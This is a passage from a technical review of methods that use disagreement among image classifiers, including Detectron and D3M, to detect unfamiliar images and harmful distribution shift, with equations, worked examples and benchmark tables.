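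*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) reports that, in ordinary ensembles, a score based on differences between the networks detected new kinds of image less well than the entropy of their averaged prediction. The paper attributes this to a lack of diversity among networks that differ only by chance, and proposes training them to differ.

No one appears to have published a test of the agreement score as Hacohen and colleagues defined it. Researchers could run one without training new networks, because the outputs used to compute any mutual information score also contain each network's top label. An ensemble of five networks would give a coarse test, because its agreement score can take only five values. The 27 networks in the four-set comparison would allow much finer thresholds.

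### Disagreement in larger models

Disagreement may also become smaller as models grow. Besides the digit classifiers of different widths, Kirsch studied ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. If a label's probability varies between networks with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $M$ independent networks varies with variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M}.$$

The average predictions of two groups of 12 networks will therefore be much more similar than the predictions of two single networks, with about one twelfth of the variance. The individual networks still disagree as much as before, but most of that disagreement is within the groups, so comparing the groups' averages doesn't show it.

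Kirsch trained 24 small residual networks on CIFAR-10 and grouped them in seven ways, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, mutual information between them on photographs of house numbers fell towards zero. Its AUROC for separating these photographs from CIFAR-10 images also declined slowly. Kirsch notes that this decline, though modest, could erase the advantage of mutual information over simpler scores. But some of the decline could be due to the number of groups falling from 24 to two, since an estimate of disagreement from two predictions is much noisier than one from 24.

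The proposed explanation for single networks is "implicit ensembling". A wide layer combines the outputs of many units, which may act like averaging many smaller networks. If so, two wide networks would differ less at the output because the differences among their smaller networks would mostly average out.

Less disagreement does not necessarily make a worse detector. Halving every image's disagreement score would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the images would stay in the same order. In Kirsch's tests on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less but detected pictures of clothing slightly better. Kirsch also cites an earlier study by Fellaji and Pennerath in which detection got significantly worse with width for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10. A fixed threshold is more fragile than the ranking, because a level of disagreement that was a good warning in small networks might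 rarely occur in large ones.

Other studies also find low disagreement in strong models. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, built more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 networks and found that higher-capacity networks often gave significantly less varied predictions. This would happen even without implicit ensembling, because more accurate networks are right more often and therefore agree more often. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) examined models that label every pixel of an image. In nearly all of them, the uncertainty meant to capture what the model had not learned was much smaller than the uncertainty attributed to the data. The imbalance was less severe in ensembles.

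Kirsch tried to recover the hidden disagreement by splitting large networks into parts. In one experiment, Kirsch took a single wide network trained on digits and learned ten masks, each selecting some of its weights. Training rewarded masks that differed from one another while still classifying the training images well. The ten subnetworks had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks, but they detected clothing pictures less well than the entropy of the original wide network did.

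Another experiment used larger pretrained models, including ResNet-152 and MaxViT, a vision transformer. These models normally average their features over all regions of an image before choosing a label. Kirsch removed that step to get a separate prediction for each region, and treated groups of regions as the members of an ensemble. The experiment tested whether disagreement among the members could identify mistakes on ImageNetV2, not whether it could detect unfamiliar images. For the ResNet-type models, the largest ensembles, with 49 members, generally improved accuracy on the images left after rejecting uncertain ones, but their probabilities were less well calibrated. Kirsch describes the results as mixed but promising. Regions can also disagree for ordinary reasons, for example because a dog occupies only one corner of the picture.

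No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested disagreement between several large vision models trained separately from scratch, which would be expensive. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that scale would help. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that as training data accumulate, the range of models that fit them narrows, so disagreement shrinks. The remaining models could then all treat images from a new category the same way. This argument is strongest when the training data are enough to determine the model. Neural networks may still disagree in directions that the data do not cover.

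## Models trained to disagree on unfamiliar data

Networks that differ only in random seed may agree on an unfamiliar image because training led them all to the same answer, even if other answers would have fitted the training data equally well. Several methods search for those other answers by training a model to match the known labels and, where those labels allow it, to disagree with another model on new images. If training finds such a model, the known data don't determine the labels of the new images, whereas if it fails, they probably do.

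### The largest possible disagreement

The idea comes from a theory that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010 about using a classifier on data from a new source. Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the new one and $\mathcal H$ the set of two-category classifiers under consideration. The HΔH-divergence is

$$d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P,Q)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|P(h\neq h')-Q(h\neq h')\big|.$$

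It is twice the largest change in disagreement that any pair of classifiers in $\mathcal H$ can show between the two sources. If the most extreme pair disagrees on 5% of training images and 45% of new ones, the divergence is 0.8. It limits how much worse a classifier can do on the new source:

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h)\le \mathrm{err}_P(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P,Q)+\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the smallest total error that any single classifier in $\mathcal H$ can achieve on the two sources. Measuring it requires labels from the new source.

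A discriminator can use any difference between the sources, but the HΔH-divergence depends only on sets of images on which two classifiers in $\mathcal H$ disagree. A difference that no classifier in $\mathcal H$ can use, such as a slight rounding of pixel values, therefore doesn't affect the divergence.

Given enough training, two large neural networks could agree on every training image and disagree on every image in a new sample from the same source, because they can use almost any difference between the images to tell the two sets apart. Practical methods must therefore limit how much they train networks to disagree.

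Searching over all pairs of networks is also intractable, as Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, point out. Newer methods fix one classifier $h$, usually the one already in use, and train only a second one, $f$, called the critic. The critic's aim is to maximise the disagreement discrepancy,

$$Q(f\neq h)-P(f\neq h).$$

### Flagging single images

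*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* applies this approach to individual images. It assumes that the user has a trained classifier, its labelled training images and a new unlabelled collection that mixes familiar and unfamiliar images. The method has four steps:

1. Copy the classifier and choose an arbitrary label for the copy, such as "cat".
2. Give that label to every image in the unlabelled collection, and continue training the copy on these images together with the correctly labelled ones.
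3. Stop when accuracy on held-out familiar images is highest.
4. Repeat with a different arbitrary label for each copy, then measure how far the copies' probabilities differ on each image.

Suppose the known categories are cats, dogs and birds, and the collection also contains foxes. One copy learns to label the foxes "cat" and another learns to label them "dog". The first copy's training data also includes some dogs labelled "cat", but these contradict the many correctly labelled dogs. Networks usually fit such mislabelled images late in training, so if training stops early, the first copy still labels dogs correctly. The copies then disagree about foxes but agree about dogs.

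The paper proves that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network when the images form well-separated clusters of similar size. In an experiment with images of house numbers, the digits 0 to 4 were familiar and 5 to 9 were new. The network fitted the new digits first. Accuracy on held-out familiar digits began to fall after seven passes through the data, as the network started to fit the wrong labels.

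The suspicion score is the average total variation distance between pairs of copies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for two networks that are certain of different labels. The tests compared three copies trained this way with an ordinary ensemble of five networks and with a discriminator trained to separate the labelled images from the unlabelled collection:

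| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary ensemble, AUROC | Discriminator, AUROC | Regularised disagreement, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| House numbers, digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 92% | 81% | 95% |
| Five CIFAR-10 classes | The other five | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| Fifty CIFAR-100 classes | The other fifty | 78% | 66% | 81% |

The discriminator is enough when the unfamiliar images look very different from the training data, but training for disagreement helps when they come from new categories in the same dataset. On a set of medical tests that included X-rays of unseen diseases, training for disagreement reached an average AUROC of 91%, compared with 85% for the best alternative.

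These scores still produce many false alarms. In the CIFAR-10 test with five new classes, a threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar images also flagged 43% of familiar ones, compared with 61% for the ordinary ensemble.

The main tests also made the task easier by using an unlabelled collection in which half the images were unfamiliar. The method works with a smaller share of unfamiliar images, but it needs some examples of the new categories. It can't detect a single unfamiliar image as it arrives. The paper's proposed use is in a hospital that collects X-rays for a week and then searches them for a new disease.

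### Agree to Disagree

In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) also train models to disagree, but because networks tend to rely on the simplest feature that separates the training classes, even if that feature is missing or misleading elsewhere. In one of their illustrations, a classifier recognises African crowned cranes by their spiky crown and so mistakes a porcupine for a crane. A second model that must disagree about the porcupine has to use a feature other than the crown, such as the beak or the red throat pouch.

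They train the first model normally. The second model's loss has one term for fitting the training labels and another that penalises agreement with the first model on unlabelled OOD images. For two categories, if the models give the first category probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the penalty is

$$-\ln\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big).$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that two labels drawn independently from the models' outputs would differ. If both models give the first category 90%, this probability is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model gives it 10% instead, the probability is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. With more than two categories, the method treats the first model's top label as one category and all other labels as the second. Training both models at once was unstable, so Pagliardini and colleagues trained them one after the other.

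The justification for training a second model to disagree with the first resembles the HΔH bound. Suppose some classifier fits the training data and makes no errors on the new images. The first model's error rate on the new images then equals its rate of disagreement with that classifier. This can't exceed the largest disagreement on those images between the first model and any classifier that fits the training data. A second model trained to fit the same data but disagree as much as possible on the new images gives an estimate of this maximum.

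The argument assumes that a correct answer exists for the new images, so it covers covariate shift but not noise or new categories. Disagreement could still be a useful warning in those cases.

### Disagreement on ImageNet without OOD images

Agree to Disagree requires a separate set of OOD images, and comparing every pair of models is expensive. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, replace the OOD images with hard training images. During training, each image's disagreement term has the weight

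$$\alpha_n=\frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}},$$

where $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's loss on that image and $\bar\ell$ is the average loss in the current batch. Images that the ensemble gets wrong have a high weight. All the weights are low early in training, when nearly every image is hard and the loss says little about which ones are unusual.

To save computation, the method applies the penalty to one random pair of models per batch. With five models, this cut the time for one pass through the training data from 585 seconds to 53. All the models also share one frozen pretrained network, and only their last two layers differ.

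Rubinstein and colleagues use a new detection score, the predictive diversity score. For each category, it takes the highest probability that any model gives, then adds these values up. (They also divide by the number of categories, which doesn't affect the ranking of images.) If every model is certain of its label, the sum is the number of different labels. The AUROCs for ensembles of five were:

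| Ensemble and score | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Mildly corrupted ImageNet | Heavily corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, highest averaged probability | 95.8% | 91.1% | 61.9% | 83.5% |
| Ordinary, predictive diversity | 59.2% | 58.9% | 56.5% | 62.5% |
| Trained to disagree, predictive diversity | 97.7% | 94.1% | 68.1% | 89.4% |

Diversity was a poor score for the ordinary ensemble because its five models usually agreed, even on unfamiliar images. They gave an average of 1.05 different labels to an ImageNet test image and 1.23 to an OpenImage-O photograph. The models shared most of their layers, which probably made them agree more than fully separate networks would. The ensemble trained to detect new categories gave an average of 1.36 labels to an ImageNet image, 4.11 to an OpenImage-O photograph and 4.68 to an iNaturalist one. This is good evidence that label agreement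 can separate familiar from unfamiliar photographs if the models have been trained to differ.

Better detection came with lower accuracy. The ensemble that best detected new categories was 82.9% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 85.4% for a single model. The one that best detected corruption was 1.0% accurate. On average, its five models gave 5.00 different labels even to ordinary test images, so the agreement score would be 1/5 for practically every image, and only the probabilities still distinguished familiar images from unfamiliar ones. This ensemble could serve as a detector alongside a normal classifier but couldn't replace one.

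Measuring disagreement wasn't always necessary for the best result either. In an ensemble trained with this method, average energy, which ignores differences between the models, matched the diversity score on iNaturalist. Mutual information, which does measure disagreement, had an AUROC of only 58.6% there.

### Testing a whole batch

A user may only need to know whether the classifier still works on incoming images, not which of them are unfamiliar. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) proposes a test for this called Detectron, which measures how easily new models can learn to disagree with the deployed classifier on a small batch of these images.

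For a deployed classifier $f$ and a batch of $N$ unlabelled images, the test works as follows:

1. Train a critic to fit the original training labels and disagree with $f$ on the batch.
2. Remove the images on which the critic disagrees with $f$, and train another critic on the rest. Continue for up to five critics.
3. Record the share of the batch on which any critic disagreed.
4. Do the same for 100 batches of $N$ held-out familiar images.
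5. Raise an alarm if the share for the new batch is above the 95th percentile of the shares for the familiar batches.

On batch images, the critic's loss is

$$-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c\neq f(x)}\ln g_c(x),$$

where $g_c(x)$ is the critic's probability for category $c$. This pushes the critic to spread its probability evenly over every label except the one that $f$ chose. Each batch image has a weight of $1/(N+1)$, so that disagreeing on the whole batch is worth less than correctly labelling one more training image. Training also stops if accuracy on held-out familiar images falls by more than 5%.

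As a made-up example, take a batch of 20 images:

| Critic | Images it trains on from the batch | New disagreements | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Third | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Fourth | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Fifth | 9 | 0 | 11 |

The critics disagree with $f$ on 11 images, or 55%. If the threshold, the 95th percentile for familiar batches, is 8 images, the test raises an alarm. It would not raise one for 7 images, or 35%, because critics trained to disagree often reach that level on familiar images.

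A simpler design would train a critic on half the batch and count disagreements on the other half. Ginsberg and colleagues prove a result for this case. If the two sources are the same, the critic disagrees on more of $n$ new images than of $n$ familiar ones with probability at most

$$\frac12\left(1-4^{-n}\binom{2n}{n}\right),$$

which is 41% for $n=10$. The probability is below one half because the two counts are sometimes equal. A higher probability would prove that the sources differ. But splitting a batch of 20 leaves very few images for either purpose, so Detectron trains and counts on the same images. Its control over false alarms comes from treating the familiar batches in exactly the same way.

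Ginsberg and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10.1, the re-collected photographs, and Camelyon17, the tissue images from another hospital. They also tried a version that compares the entropy of the averaged predictions of $f$ and its critics instead of counting disagreements. The table gives the share of new batches that each test flagged, with a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | Camelyon17, 10 images | Camelyon17, 50 images |
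|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23% | 74% | 10% | 13% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% |

Detectron's largest improvement was on Camelyon17, where agreement among ordinary networks also predicted accuracy poorly. It flagged nearly every batch of ten images, while an ordinary ensemble did little better than chance. The critics evidently fit the first hospital's images in ways that gave different answers on the second hospital's images.

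On CIFAR-10.1, the discriminator flagged no more batches than expected by chance, but Detectron and ordinary ensembles often detected a change. This is further evidence that disagreement is more closely related to how difficult images are than to how far they are from the training data. Ginsberg and colleagues also found that accuracy was higher on the images that remained after they removed those on which critics disagreed.

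The difference in disagreement between CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10 depends heavily on how long the critics are trained. In a test with 100 images, it was largest after about 50 training batches. With much more training, the critics learned to disagree on nearly everything in both sets, and the difference shrank.

Calling what Detectron detects "harmful" shift also goes further than the evidence. The theorem shows only that the sources differ. Accuracy fell on all three main test datasets, so those tests don't establish whether Detectron would ignore a change that leaves accuracy intact.

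### A monitor that ignores harmless shifts

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) directly addresses harmless shifts. Its monitor, D3M, also avoids training new critics for each batch, which would require keeping the original training data.

D3M uses a classifier whose last layer outputs a probability distribution over raw scores for each image. It samples from this distribution many times to produce many possible labellings of a batch, compares each labelling with the classifier's normal predictions, and records the highest disagreement rate. It first does this for many familiar batches to set a threshold, then compares the rate for each new batch with that threshold. After the initial training, it needs only the classifier and the stored disagreement rates.

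At first, the possible labellings mostly agreed with the normal predictions. To increase the variety, Nguyen and colleagues rescale the sampled scores by a number called the temperature, turn them into probabilities and draw a random label instead of taking the most probable one. With this random draw and a temperature of 1, the expected disagreement rate of each labelling is exactly one minus the classifier's average confidence in its own labels. D3M may therefore work much like a monitor of average confidence, even though its theory concerns disagreement between models.

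With 50 images per batch, D3M flagged 74% of CIFAR-10.1 batches, compared with 83% for the disagreement version of Detectron. On Camelyon17, the rates were 99% for D3M and 96% for Detectron. With ten images per batch, D3M flagged 40% on CIFAR-10.1 and 89% on Camelyon17, compared with 37% and 97% for Detectron. The comparison gives D3M an advantage because its tests allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, while the Detectron figures are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues reported for a 5% rate. D3M's results also varied more between runs. On a heart disease dataset with 50 patients per batch, its detection rate averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

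The evidence on harmless shifts comes from hospital records, not images. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed on data from later half-year periods, and D3M raised few alarms. In a second test, they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added patients from other age groups. Performance fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the other methods.

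An idealised version of D3M with two categories has proven guarantees. Among all models whose error on the training distribution is below a set limit, it finds the largest disagreement with the deployed classifier, first on familiar data and then on new data. If no such model disagrees more on the new data, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of training examples. If the largest disagreement is higher on the new data, D3M will detect this with high probability, given a large enough batch.

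This guarantee doesn't cover some harmful shifts. One model may disagree with the deployed classifier more on the new data, while a different model disagrees with it even more on familiar data, so the largest disagreement doesn't rise. The detection rate is then no higher than about the false-alarm rate, whatever the batch size. Nguyen and colleagues recommend deploying a more accurate classifier, because fewer models that fit the training data can then disagree with it on familiar images.

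The guarantee also defines a harmless shift by disagreement rather than accuracy. Suppose a deployed classifier relies on shape and is right about a set of new images, but another model fits the training data equally well using texture and gets them wrong. The idealised monitor could raise an alarm even though the deployed classifier is right. Nguyen and colleagues try to rule this out by requiring the increase in disagreement to be at least $2(\kappa+\epsilon)$, where $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the two sources and $\epsilon$ is the classifier's error on familiar data. But an increase in disagreement can never exceed the total variation distance, so no real shift meets this condition. The experiment with hospital records therefore supports the claim that D3M ignores harmless shifts better than the theory does.

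### A flaw in the training objective

The disagreement discrepancy is calculated by counting labels, and it can't be used to train a critic directly because the count doesn't change when the weights move slightly. Researchers use a smooth loss instead. Marchant and colleagues prove that two such losses, including Detectron's, are inconsistent when there are more than two categories, which means that even a critic that minimises the loss perfectly may not maximise the discrepancy.

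Suppose one kind of picture makes up 4% of familiar images and 5% of new ones, and the deployed classifier correctly labels it "cat". Disagreeing about these pictures adds 5 points of disagreement on new images and 4 on familiar ones, so the best critic should disagree. But if the categories are cat, dog and bird, Detectron's loss is lowest when the critic gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28, respectively. Minimizing the loss lowers the probability of "cat" but splits the rest evenly between the other two labels, so "cat" is still the top label and the critic agrees with the classifier.

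Marchant and colleagues propose the loss

$$-\ln\big(1-g_{f(x)}(x)\big),$$

which penalises only the probability of the deployed classifier's label. The critic is then free to choose (0.44, 0.56, 0), which gives the label "dog". They state that this loss, combined with the usual one on familiar images, is consistent for any number of categories. The example shows that this needs a further condition. The loss depends only on the probability of "cat", so (0.44, 0.28, 0.28) minimises it just as well, and that critic still agrees. The new loss allows the right answer but doesn't guarantee it.

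The new loss found at least as much disagreement discrepancy as an earlier loss by Rosenfeld and Garg in almost 80% of the 130 combinations of model and shift tested. When Detectron used the new loss on heart disease records with five levels of severity, the AUROC for telling shifted batches from familiar ones rose from 82% to 91% with ten patients and from 91% to 98% with 20. The new loss is equivalent to Detectron's original loss when there are only two categories, so the flaw doesn't affect the Camelyon17 results, where the only labels are "tumour" and "no tumour".

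### What each method requires

The methods differ in what the user must have when new images arrive:

| Method | What it judges | New unlabelled images | Training for new images | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised disagreement | Single images | A collection that includes unfamiliar ones | Two or more copies | Networks fit wrong labels on familiar images late |
| Agree to Disagree | Single images | A set of OOD images | A second model | One classifier can suit both sources |
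| Scalable diversification | Single images | None | None | Hard training images can stand in for unfamiliar ones |
| Detectron | A batch | 10 to 50 in the tests | Up to five critics | The correct label for a given image does not change |
| D3M | A batch | 10 to 50 in the tests | None | The same, and disagreement rises when accuracy falls |

None of the methods can detect a change in the correct labels if the images look the same as before. For example, doctors might redefine a disease, so that old scans would now have different diagnoses. Detecting such a change requires some new labels.

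Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, monitor a deployed model using a few true labels and many unlabelled images. A second model labels all the images, and the true labels correct for its mistakes. In the simplest version, which counts errors, the rate at which the two models disagree is the first estimate of the deployed model's error rate. Suppose they disagree on 20% of the unlabelled images. On the images with true labels, they disagree on 18%, but the deployed model is wrong on 25%, because the two models share some mistakes. Adding this 7-point difference to the 20% gives a corrected estimate of 27%.

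The limit on false alarms holds without any assumption about the shift or the quality of the second model. In a test with increasingly noisy CIFAR-10 images, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The deployed model's average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled images. A monitor without labels raised no alarm.
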